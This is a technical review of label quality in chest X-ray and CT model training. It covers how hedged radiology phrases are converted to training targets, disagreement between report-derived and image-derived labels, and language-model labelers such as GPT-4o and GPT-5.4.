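If about half of all hedged cases have the finding, 0 and 1 are both poor targets. In *Learning to estimate label uncertainty for automatic radiology report parsing*, Olatunji and Yao (2019) object that yes-or-no labels force image models to be confident where the evidence is weak. They trained a text network to add a degree of uncertainty to labels produced by handwritten rules.

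Pham, Le and colleagues (2019) used a simpler method called label smoothing in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*. They replaced each uncertain label in CheXpert with a random number between 0.55 and 0.85 in the version that leans positive, and between 0 and 0.3 in the version that leans negative.

Randomizing the targets only adds noise. For a random target $t$, the penalty $-t\ln p-(1-t)\ln(1-p)$ is linear in $t$, so its average depends only on the average target. The two versions are therefore equivalent on average to fixed targets of 0.70 and 0.15. Similarly, *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (Agarwal and Sinha, 2025) turns each uncertain label into 0 or 1 at random, which is equivalent on average to a fixed target of about 0.5.

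| Target for uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Mean of five findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.745 | 0.813 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.882 | 0.860 |

Smoothing raised the mean AUROC by a little over 1 point in both versions. Their targets were very different, averaging 0.15 and 0.70, but gave almost the same mean AUROC only because they suit different findings. The higher targets were better for atelectasis and the lower ones for consolidation, in line with what Irvin and colleagues had found. This agreement is weak confirmation because both teams trained on the same data and tested on the same 200 studies.

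Pham and colleagues are better known for a mean AUROC of 0.940, the best result on those studies at the time, but most of that came from methods other than smoothing. A single network with smoothing reached 0.874. It reached 0.894 when they also trained it first on X-rays that showed the broader abnormality, so that it learned to tell the specific findings apart. Averaging six different networks raised the score to 0.940. They acknowledge that they chose the smoothing ranges by trial and without a clear justification.

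### What "likely" means in numbers

A more principled target would depend on the phrase, since "most likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia is less likely" should not get the same number. One way to choose the numbers is to ask radiologists what their phrases mean, but their answers vary. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer center, found that certainty ratings for "suggestive of" varied widely from person to person, although the means for radiologists (7.8) and referring physicians (7.59) were nearly the same.

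Ratings of isolated phrases had proved unreliable, so Rabaey and colleagues asked for comparisons. They collected the 42 most frequent hedges from their reports, the most common being "or", followed by "likely" and "may". Four language models read pairs of sentences with the name of the finding hidden and chose the sentence in each pair that expressed more certainty. Each model made 8,610 judgments, ten for each of the 861 pairs of hedges. A rating system developed for competitive games turned these judgments into a score $\mu$ for each phrase. Six doctors judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the resulting order 78% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

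To convert scores to probabilities, the researchers needed two fixed points. Two radiologists read ten sentences with the lowest-ranked phrase, "less likely", and ten with the highest-ranked, "most likely". Their average estimates were 0.170 and 0.839. The curve through these points is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089(\mu - 24.89)}}.$$

Each hedged sentence gets its own score from further comparisons, so the score depends on the context as well as the phrase. The average over 2,066 hedged findings was 0.459, with averages of 0.536 for atelectasis, 0.447 for consolidation and 0.423 for pneumonia. These differences are in the same direction as the CheXpert results, but they are small. If radiologists who look at the images usually resolve "atelectasis versus consolidation" in favor of atelectasis, the wording conveys only a fraction of that preference. The radiologists estimated only the ends of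 the curve, so the values in the middle depend on its assumed shape. Rabaey and colleagues propose their probabilities as training targets but did not train an image model on them.

The right target for a phrase is how often the finding is present when a radiologist uses it, which can differ from what the radiologist intends to convey. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. They represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities, based on a survey of radiologists, and checked 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital against the reports of matching CT scans, which show more detail.

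Atelectasis was present more often than the radiologists' wording implied, and infection less often. Radiologists also tended to be too cautious with phrases like "possibly" and too confident with "likely", and their word choices varied, with one mostly writing "may" and another "likely". The training target for a word should therefore depend on the finding and the author. For edema, Wang and colleagues suggest that radiologists replace "likely" and even "present" with "may". This seems to conflict with the guess by Irvin and colleagues that hedges about edema describe likely findings, though the two teams used different hospitals and references. All the patients in the Boston data also had a CT scan, so they may not be typical.

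Surgery provides an even firmer reference. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) followed 983 patients with suspected appendicitis to a final diagnosis, using surgical, pathological and clinical records. Appendicitis was confirmed in 0.8% of patients with a negative CT report, 35.5% of those with a hedged one and 95.2% of those with a positive one.

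Two radiologists reread the full text of the 152 hedged reports, without the images, and judged that 33 of them meant "no appendicitis". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the remaining 119. Which words count as hedges is a matter of convention. This study counted "likely" as positive and "probable" as hedged.

### Arm X-rays labeled by GPT-4o

Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, repeated the simplest comparison with GPT-4o as the labeler. It read German reports on 6,903 X-ray examinations of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, and marked 25 to 29 findings per report as true, false or uncertain. For each body part, the researchers trained one network with the uncertain labels counted as true and another with them counted as false. They used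 follow-up imaging to settle uncertain cases in the test sets.

| | Uncertain as true | Uncertain as false |
|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Elbow | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Thumb | 0.76 | 0.78 |

AUROC did not differ significantly between the two treatments for any finding, at the home hospital or at a second one. The abstract concludes that uncertainty in the reports did not influence the models. But the two versions of the training data differed in only 765 of about 151,000 labels, or 0.5%. GPT-4o also failed to recognize some of the hedges, so these had the same label in both versions and could not produce a difference. In the test reports, it detected uncertainty in 147 of the 238 reports where a person had found it.

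Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge, in the preprint of the same title, that the result may simply reflect limited statistical power. The preprint also reproduces the instructions to GPT-4o, which include marking unmentioned findings as false. As in CheXpert, that rule affected far more labels than the treatment of hedges did.

### Relabeling uncertain CT findings

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, changed many more labels. They used Merlin, a collection of CT scans with reports, in which a language model had marked 30 findings per scan as present, absent or undetermined. They compared five treatments of the undetermined labels:

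- leaving them out
- a target of 0.5
- a third class
- a ranking in which "undetermined" lies between "absent" and "present"
- counting them as negative with 30% of the normal weight

The AUROC ranged only from 0.860 to 0.871. The low-weight negative labels did slightly better than leaving the labels out, by 0.9 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave every undetermined label a definite value. The AUROC was 0.828 with all of them negative, 0.785 with all of them positive and 0.770 with random values, compared with 0.856 when they were left out. So the choice of cautious treatment mattered little, but giving the labels full weight as definite answers lowered the AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.09.

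The result for random values looks odd next to the first experiment, where a constant target of 0.5 scored at least 0.860. Random values and a constant 0.5 have the same average penalty and would give the same result with unlimited data. With a limited number of scans, however, a network can memorize which ones happened to get a 1, and so learn noise that a constant target does not contain. This is a practical reason to prefer smoothing to random values.

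For comparison, Li and colleagues also flipped definite labels at random. Flipping 40% of them reduced the AUROC to 0.529, barely better than chance. By the noise formula, these flips should not change the ranking, since $a + b$ is 0.8, but the model would need 25 times as many scans. Flipping all of them gave 0.135, close to the 0.144 ($1 - 0.856$) that the formula predicts from an exact reversal of the ranking.

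The experiment by Li and colleagues does not isolate the effect of hedges, because "undetermined" covers both findings that the report hedges and findings that it does not mention. Counting them all as positive presumably gave many patients findings that no radiologist had considered. The drop to 0.785 therefore does not show what would happen if only "possible" and "likely" were counted as positive.

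### When the choice matters

The treatment of hedges can only matter if they make up a large part of the training labels. CheXpert's five findings fit this pattern fairly well. The middle column gives the share of positive labels that would come from hedges if all hedges counted as positive.

| Finding | Share from hedges | Gap between best and worst treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 11% | 0.8 points |
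| Edema | 19% | 1.3 points |
| Enlarged heart | 22% | 2.6 points |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 4.7 points |
| Consolidation | 65% | 4.0 points |

Five findings and 200 studies are little evidence, but the pattern also accounts for the arm X-rays, where hedges were rare. Pneumonia, with a share of 77%, would be the most revealing test, but Irvin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

A large number of hedges is not enough, however. In the appendicitis study, treating the hedged reports as negative would give error rates of $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.03$, and treating them as positive would give $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.19$. If the errors were unrelated to the images, a model would need about 1.5 times as many cases as with perfect labels under the first treatment and 1.6 times as many under the second. But radiologists hedge most on borderline scans, such as those showing an appendix just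 above normal width, and errors on borderline images do little harm to the ranking. The treatment does more harm when the hedge does not reflect the strength of the evidence in the image, as with "stable" hearts, or when it covers two findings of which only one is usually present.

The cut-off needs correcting too, because counting hedges as positive raises a model's scores and a fixed cut-off then flags more patients.

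The most direct way to choose a target is to measure $r$. For each finding, radiologists could look at 100 images whose reports hedge about it and record how often it is present. This would estimate $r$ to within about 10 percentage points, which is probably enough to distinguish the $r$ of a finding like atelectasis from that of one like consolidation.

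## Where reports and images disagree

Checking report labels against the images takes radiologists' time, so it is rarely done, but CheXpert's 500 test studies have labels from both sources. Each image label is the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the X-rays. For the report labels, another radiologist read only the impression section of each original report. Jain and colleagues compared the two sets. Because a person read the reports, none of the disagreement comes from a program misreading them.

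### Five hundred studies labeled twice

The comparison covers the eight labels that the image readers gave to at least 50 studies. Counting every hedged mention as right instead of wrong raised the average Cohen's kappa from 0.31 to 0.43 and the average F1 from 0.47 to 0.56.

The counts in the table exclude hedged mentions, so they cover only definite disagreements. "Enlarged cardiomediastinum" means the outline of the heart and the large vessels around it is too wide. An enlarged heart is one possible cause.

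| Label | Positive on the image | Positive on the image, negative in the report | Negative on the image, positive in the report | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Support devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |
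| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| No finding | 62 | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |

Reports tend to miss enlarged hearts and overstate effusions. Even with hedges counted as correct, only 50 of the 151 enlarged hearts had a positive report label. Of the 104 effusions, 93 had one, but the reports also described an effusion in 65 patients in whose images the five readers saw none. In the earlier noise formula, $a$ would be 0.67 for enlarged hearts, so a model trained on such labels could rank patients well and still flag almost nobody at a cut-off of 0.5.

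The last row is perhaps the most surprising. The image readers found 62 studies normal and the report reader found 64, but only 24 were in both groups.

### Unmentioned hearts and remembered fluid

A radiologist with access to the images, the full reports and both sets of labels then looked for the reasons for the disagreements. Many of the enlarged hearts missing from the report labels belong to patients in intensive care, who are X-rayed repeatedly. In one example, the impression describes an opacity at the base of the left lung but doesn't mention the enlarged heart. The X-ray had not been ordered to check the heart, and radiologists in intensive care tend to mention the heart only when it has changed significantly.

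Effusions and edema that appear in the report but not in the image readers' labels are mostly there because the radiologist was comparing the film with an earlier one, as in "decreased pulmonary edema". Other reports use phrases such as "trace residual" and "nearly resolved" for amounts of fluid that the image readers often judged too small to count. Radiologists also differ in how much fluid they need to see before they call it an effusion.

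Some findings appear in the body of the report but not in the impression. To measure how much this matters, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists label the two sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately. The average kappa between the sections was 0.31 across four findings, and 0.20 for atelectasis. Although the same radiologist wrote both sections about the same image, they agreed about as poorly as the reports and images in the CheXpert test set.

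Some disagreements come from labeling conventions rather than medical judgment. The report reader had instructions to mark only the most specific finding, so a report of edema got no label for lung opacity, the broader category, while the image readers marked both. Jain and colleagues suspect that this also explains the 223 missed cases of enlarged cardiomediastinum. But the convention applies only when the report reader has marked the heart itself as enlarged, which, based on the counts, happened in at most 65 of these cases. The remaining cases, at least 158, were most likely missed because the impression did not mention the cardiomediastinal outline.

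A few disagreements are borderline cases or plain mistakes. One report listed a "possible small right pleural effusion", which was borderline on review. Another omitted an effusion that was visible on the film.

### The same gap in other collections

Olatunji and colleagues had 1,000 X-rays labeled from both the images and the reports, and the labels show a similar pattern. Radiologists found 121 enlarged hearts on the images and 37 in the reports, but only about 13 were in both. Nearly every device or foreign body in the reports was visible on the image, but the reports left out more than half of those that were visible. Consolidation was more common in the reports, with 257 cases compared to 143 on the images. Two radiologists reviewed a selection of the disagreements and attributed the vast majority to findings that need no action, such as surgical staples, catheters, arthritis of the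 spine and anything unchanged since the last X-ray.

*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. Radiologists identified 1,080 enlarged hearts in a sample of 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies, and the public report labels were positive for 14 of them. Only 55 of the 1,066 misses came from reports that explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart. The other reports did not mention one.

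That sample probably exaggerates the problem. Under the public labels, 92% of its studies are "No Finding", so their reports hardly mentioned abnormalities of any kind. The paper's abstract also emphasizes that nearly half of the "No Finding" studies had an enlarged heart, but the researchers had built the sample so that half of all its studies did. In the 14,200 examinations they drew it from, the share seems to have been nearer 8%.

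Labels that radiologists record directly from images can also omit findings. MURA, a public collection of arm and hand X-rays, uses normal-or-abnormal codes that radiologists entered while reading the images. When Oakden-Rayner relabeled 714 studies, he found that the original codes had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The MURA team said privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The omissions therefore begin with what radiologists think is worth recording, whether in a code or a report.

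Rafferty and Rajan seem to contradict this. They showed two radiologists 240 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert along with the public labels, and each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels in either collection. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 141 images. When Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for those images, the text supported the radiologist in 125 cases. Most of these labels were wrong because the program had misread the report, as it did with the Boston patient's pneumonia.

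The sampling explains much of the difference. Rafferty and Rajan chose 20 images for each of six labels per collection, and five of the six labels name a disease. Checking a disease label can reveal a false positive but not an omission, so only the 40 "No Finding" images had much chance of revealing something that a report had left out. Misreading is a common cause of false positive labels, while false negatives come mainly from findings that the report doesn't mention.

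The gap can also be small. For whether an X-ray is normal, *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* gives a kappa of 0.94 between labels mined from reports and an expert consensus on ChestX-ray14 images, but the kappa for "no finding" in the CheXpert test set was 0.29. The CheXpert report reader saw only impressions, and only one study in eight was normal on the image, so many patients had some minor abnormality that a report could reasonably omit.

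### A model more accurate than its labels

Chest X-ray models work despite being trained on labels this poor. Irvin and colleagues compared their final model with the report labels from their automatic labeler, judging both against the five radiologists' image labels.

A set of yes-or-no labels has one detection rate and one false alarm rate, so it is a single point on a graph of the two. A model's scores form a curve on the same graph, with a point for each possible cut-off. If the labels' point lies below the curve, some cut-off lets the model catch more true cases with the same number of false alarms.

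Irvin and colleagues first counted every hedged label as wrong, and the report labels lay below the model's curve for all five findings. They then counted every hedged label as right, and the report labels still lay on or below the curve for an enlarged heart, edema, consolidation and pleural effusion, but not for atelectasis. The report labels for atelectasis include about as many hedges as definite positives, so the second method automatically credits them with many correct answers.

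A model can detect enlarged hearts better than the report labels it learns from. In Jain and colleagues' counts, the report labels caught 33% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Irvin and colleagues' model had an AUROC of at least 0.90 for this finding, and a model with a typical ROC curve at 0.90 would catch just over half of all cases at the same false alarm rate. The noise formula allows for this if the omissions in reports depend on the referring doctor's question and not on how the heart looks.

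The result depends partly on image labels, because the researchers used 200 studies with such labels to choose how to treat hedges and which saved versions of the model to combine. They also ran no significance test. More importantly, the reference favors the model. The five radiologists worked from the same images as the model, so a report that correctly notes some remaining edema loses points when the image alone doesn't show it. This may account for part of the model's lead on edema and effusion. It does not easily explain the result for enlarged hearts, where reports lose points mainly because they don't mention the finding.

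Fytas and colleagues found something similar at a hospital in Cambridge, where they had 650 studies with separate labels from the images and the reports. They tested a large group of models, most of which had been trained on report labels and no image labels. The models still agreed better with the image labels. For consolidation, their mean AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 or 0.74 against the report labels.

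### An image model that teaches a report reader

If an image model is more accurate than the labels it learned from, it can be used to make better labels. VisualCheXbert, the system that Jain and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. Train an image model on CheXpert's X-rays with the usual report labels.
2. Run it on the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to get a probability for each of the 14 labels.
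3. Train a language model to predict those probabilities from the impressions of the matching reports.
4. For each finding, fit a small formula that turns the language model's 14 outputs into a yes or no.

The usual roles are reversed in the third step, where the image is the auxiliary input and the report is the target input. Write $f(x)$ for the image model's score on X-ray $x$. For a report $r$, the language model can at best learn

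$$t(r) = \sum_x P(x \mid r)\, f(x),$$

the average score of the X-rays that come with such a report. Suppose an impression mentions edema and a breathing tube but not the heart. If 70% of the X-rays behind such impressions score 0.9 for an enlarged heart and the others score 0.2, the label becomes 0.69. The old labeler would have left a blank, which training then treats as a negative.

A report's label for one condition can help predict the image label for another. When Jain and colleagues compared the human reader's report labels with the image labels, the odds of a lung opacity were 7.9 times as high if the report made a hedged mention of edema. The odds of support devices were 0.28 times as high if the report mentioned atelectasis, perhaps because radiologists seldom mention it in the intensive care patients who have most of the devices. A label predicted this way is a guess about the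 image rather than a record of what the radiologist wrote.

### Where the F1 gain comes from

On the 500 test studies, VisualCheXbert's labels had an average F1 of 0.68 against the image labels. The CheXpert labeler's averaged 0.54, even with hedges counted as positive or negative for each finding, whichever scored better. Much of the 0.14 gain comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73. But the image readers marked this finding in 253 of the 500 studies, so a labeler that called every study positive would score 0.67 on it. Without this finding, the average gain is about 0.085.

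In the fourth step, Jain and colleagues fitted the formulas on the test studies. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the formula for each study on the other 499, so no study was used to determine its own label. The scores are therefore a fair estimate of what the method achieves with 499 image labels from the same hospital and the same readers. The old labeler was not fitted to these labels. Two further versions in the paper make it possible to separate the effect of the fitting from that of the image model.

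| Report reader | Image labels used for the final step | Average F1 | Without enlarged cardiomediastinum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeler | None | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| CheXpert labeler with fitted formulas | The other 499 test studies | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Language model with simple cut-offs | 200 validation studies | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| VisualCheXbert | The other 499 test studies | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Fitting the formulas to the old labeler's output produces 0.11 of the 0.14 improvement. When both labelers get the same fitting, the language model trained on image scores is ahead by 0.03, a real but modest advantage. A hospital could get most of the improvement by having radiologists label a few hundred images and correcting its existing report labels to match.

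VisualCheXbert also agreed with the image labels better than the radiologist who read the reports, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. The comparison is uneven because VisualCheXbert's task was to predict the image labels, whereas the radiologist recorded what the impression stated and followed a convention that left broad categories blank.

The gains are largest for findings that reports leave out. F1 rose by 0.16 for an enlarged heart and 0.14 for lung opacity, but by only 0.01 for edema, and it fell by 0.01 for pleural effusion. The language model did little to correct findings that radiologists had carried over from earlier films, though in principle it could learn that "decreased" edema is often invisible.

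### Image models trained on the new labels

Better labels are meant to produce better image models. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on several versions of the CheXpert labels and tested it against the image labels. The table gives the AUROC.

| | CheXpert labels, hedges negative | CheXpert labels, hedges positive | VisualCheXbert labels |
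|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Edema | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Lung opacity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Support devices | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| No finding | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average weighted by frequency | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The weighted average rose significantly, from 0.83 to 0.87, but nearly all of the gain came from atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum. The other six labels gained less than half a point on average over the version with negative hedges. Enlarged heart and lung opacity, which had large F1 gains, gained only about 1 point of AUROC each. The noise formula predicts this if the old labels' omissions were mostly unrelated to the image.

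The test was not fully independent, because the formulas that produced VisualCheXbert's training labels had been fitted on the same 500 studies. The paper does not discuss this. The leak is limited, since each formula has only about 15 adjustable numbers, too few to encode individual X-rays. But the training labels still reflect which combinations of findings these five radiologists tended to call positive, and that would help most with a loosely defined label such as enlarged cardiomediastinum. A test on X-rays from another hospital, with different readers, would show how much of the 4 points remains.

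Models trained on the old labels can also do better than this comparison suggests. Irvin and colleagues averaged over many saved networks trained on CheXpert's own labels and reached 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.90 for an enlarged heart on the same test studies. The network trained on VisualCheXbert labels reached 0.84 and 0.83.

### A ranking turned upside down

The AUROC of 0.30 for enlarged cardiomediastinum is well below chance. The model tended to give higher scores to patients with a normal outline than to those with an enlarged one, and reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.70.

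If label errors are unrelated to the image, the ranking reverses only when $a + b$ exceeds 1, which is exactly when kappa is negative. In the test set, kappa for this finding was between −0.05 and 0.10, so the report labels contained almost no information about the image. With kappa this close to zero, random errors would usually leave a model's AUROC near 0.50. An AUROC as low as 0.30 suggests that the model could predict the errors from the X-ray.

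An enlarged heart widens the whole outline of the cardiomediastinum, so enlarged cardiomediastinum should be more common than an enlarged heart. In CheXpert's test images it is, with 253 cases against 151. But in the training labels, only 9,020 studies are positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum, while 23,002 are positive for an enlarged heart. At least 13,982 studies are therefore labeled positive for an enlarged heart but not for enlarged cardiomediastinum. The likely cause is that a radiologist who sees an enlarged heart writes "cardiomegaly", and the labeler leaves enlarged cardiomediastinum blank, which becomes a negative.

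Counting hedges as positive then adds 10,148 positives. If many of these come from phrases such as "stable" contours, which radiologists also use for normal hearts, the model is trained on obviously large hearts labeled negative and normal ones labeled positive. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but the mechanism is the same as in the hypothetical hospital where radiologists left the heart out of their reports on patients with tubes.

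### Four radiologists relabel a collapsed lung

The cleanest way to measure how much report labels hurt a model's performance is to relabel the training images by eye and train the same networks again. Hallinan, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this with ChestX-ray14 in *Detection of Pneumothorax with Deep Learning Models*. According to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*, four radiologists reviewed the collection and marked 5,138 X-rays as showing a pneumothorax, compared with 5,302 in the text-derived labels. The researchers then trained three types of network on each set of labels.

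The networks trained on the radiologists' labels did significantly better than those trained on text-derived labels on images from the same collection. The difference was larger on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore, where the networks trained on text-derived labels did markedly worse than they had on the original collection.

The two sets contain nearly the same number of positives, so the problem was which X-rays had the label. One possible explanation is the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner found in most of the text-labeled cases. Among the X-rays without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. A network can do well on such labels by detecting drains, but that would be of little use in an emergency department, where most patients with a collapsed lung have not been treated yet. It is unclear from Health Imaging's account whether this happened in Singapore.

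Dunnmon and colleagues found little difference between report labels and hand labels, but their hand labels came from the same reading of the images as the reports. Hallinan and colleagues used labels from new readings and did find a difference. They still concluded that the automatic labels give reasonable performance and that developers must weigh the improvement from new readings against the much higher cost of radiologists' time.

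### How far to trust the image readers

All these comparisons treat the image label as correct, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Radiologists who label images for research usually don't have the patient's history, earlier films or the reason for the X-ray. Irvin and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists interpret chest X-rays less accurately without this information. The radiologist who settled disagreements for Fytas and colleagues said that consolidation can look like any other opacity, and that in normal practice radiologists use the clinical history to decide which word to write.

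Image readers also disagree with one another. At Cambridge, two radiologists labeled the same 650 images and, separately, the matching reports. Their kappa on the reports was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four main findings, but on the images it ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for pleural effusion. After a senior radiologist resolved the conflicts, the final image labels for atelectasis agreed better with the reports than the two readers' image labels had agreed with each other.

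The high kappa on reports measures how clear the text is, because both readers were interpreting one radiologist's written opinion. A fair comparison with agreement on images would have two radiologists each write a report on the same patient. Still, because agreement on images was low, a report's disagreement with a single image reader is weak evidence against the report.

The image label also depends on how strict the readers are. Oakden-Rayner checked 50 ChestX-ray14 images per label under two rules, one that accepted any plausible sign and one closer to clinical practice. The atelectasis labels were 80% correct under the permissive rule and 50% correct under the clinical rule. At Cambridge, the senior radiologist's verdicts on atelectasis nearly always matched a rule that counted the finding as present if either reader had marked it (kappa about 0.90), but agreed far less with a rule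 that required both readers to mark it (kappa 0.21).

Oakden-Rayner accepts that reports draw on information the image reader lacks, but argues that a blind review may still produce better training labels, because a model can learn only from the features of the image. The model does see only the image, but the best labels don't necessarily come from someone who sees only the image. If patients with a fever and a faint opacity usually turn out to have pneumonia, a model can learn how much a faint opacity matters from the labels of a radiologist who knew about the fever, whereas a blind reader's labels reflect only what that reader already sees.

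The objection about context is much stronger for some findings than for others, and it is weak for enlarged hearts. The radiologists who worked with Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues saw both the report and the image, and they still marked 1,066 enlarged hearts that the report labels had missed. In nearly all of these cases, the report did not comment on the heart's size, so the radiologists had no opposing opinion to weigh.

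With consolidation, the reports may well be closer to the truth. Of the 148 Cambridge studies with a positive report label, 93 had no positive image label, and the missing history is a plausible reason. For fluid that has almost cleared, the report label describes the patient's condition, while the image label describes what is visible today. Showing which label is right would require a more sensitive test, such as the CT scans that Wang and colleagues used to check radiologists' wording.

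The choice of labels can change how models rank as well as how they score. Fytas and colleagues ranked their models by the image labels and again by the report labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. But for atelectasis, among the models that combine images with text and had received further training on local data, the correlation was about 0.21, with a margin of error of 0.22. A hospital choosing among those models could pick a different one depending on whether it used the image labels or the report labels.

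*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a benchmark whose labels are meant to agree with both the report and the image. A language model extracted labels from the reports, and 17 chest radiologists from four countries checked them against the images without seeing the reports. Three radiologists reviewed each study and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". This can filter out labels with no visible basis, but it is probably weaker at catching omissions, because the radiologists start from a list of suggested findings and have to notice for themselves what is missing.

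## Chest scans labeled by language models

A language model can replace handwritten labeling rules, as GPT-4o did for the arm X-rays. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) spent about $3 labeling the reports for 50,000 CT volumes this way. It is less clear whether labels that match the reports more closely also produce better image models. Much of the evidence comes from CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans and their reports from a hospital in Istanbul.

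### How CT-RATE got its labels

*Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the collection. They used Google Translate to translate the radiologists' Turkish reports, and final-year medical students corrected the English. The team then labeled 1,000 reports by hand for 18 abnormalities, such as lung nodules and enlarged lymph nodes. They used 800 of these to fine-tune RadBERT, a small language model pretrained on four million radiology reports, and the other 200 to check it. RadBERT labeled the remaining 24,692 reports.

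The labels draw on both the report's detailed findings and its impression, because some abnormalities appear in only one. This avoids one source of omissions in CheXpert's labels. As in CheXpert, a finding that the report does not mention counts as absent.

### A second reading by GPT-5.4

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the same reports. They instructed it to infer nothing from the clinical context and to count hedged findings as present. A content filter blocked 12 reports, which left 24,434 reports with 439,812 labels.

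GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels. Because most findings are absent from most reports, chance alone would produce about 69% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.884. Nearly a third of the roughly 15,800 disputed labels concern enlarged lymph nodes. For that finding, agreement was 79.4% and kappa only 0.309. Some of the disputed reports mention only nodes a few millimeters across but are labeled positive in CT-RATE. Others use the abbreviation "LAP" or give a size without stating whether it is abnormal.

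A radiology fellow compared samples of the disputed labels with the reports, and a board-certified radiologist finalized the decisions. For enlarged lymph nodes, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disputes. For the other findings, they sided with it in 72 of 97, so the old label was right about a quarter of the time. (These counts leave out four cases in which the text supported both labels.)

The samples contain only disputed cases, so they overstate the error rate of the old CT-RATE labels. The radiologists also annotated 100 randomly chosen reports in full. Measured against those annotations, the CT-RATE labels needed little correction for most findings and had an average F1 of 0.938. GPT-5.4 scored 0.951, and a majority vote of GPT-5.4, its smaller version and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.960.

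Voting has the same weakness with language models as with handwritten rules. All the voters read the same report, and voting can't reveal a mistake they all make. *Med-AR* (2026), a study in which seven language models labeled chest X-ray reports, warns that agreement between models shows only that the extraction is reproducible.

These figures measure agreement with the report, not with the scan. Hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest, had the highest agreement of the 18 findings, at 99.6%. But when Li, Ming and colleagues had Chinese radiologists reread CT-RATE cases labeled positive for it, the radiologists considered only 33.9% of them reportable by local standards. GPT-5.4's labels could not reflect this difference, because the Turkish reports mention a hernia.

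### Against rules and radiologists

How much a language model improves on rule-based labeling depends on the text. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, tested labelers on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had annotated. The small language model they trained for the task had an average F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.886 for CheXpert's rules and 0.905 for CheXbert, an older and more specialized language model.

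Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, found a larger gap on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists had filled in a template with 14 fields but could edit the text afterwards. The rules accepted only exact matches, so they often failed when a field had been edited.

| Labeler | F1 | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|
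| Rules | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-10b, one of the two best language models | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Rules first, then a language model where they fail | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The radiologists and Falcon3-10b got the same share of fields right, so the difference in F1 presumably comes from rare values. Model size also matters. The weakest of the 22 language models had 1.5 billion parameters and an F1 of 0.65, well below that of the rules.

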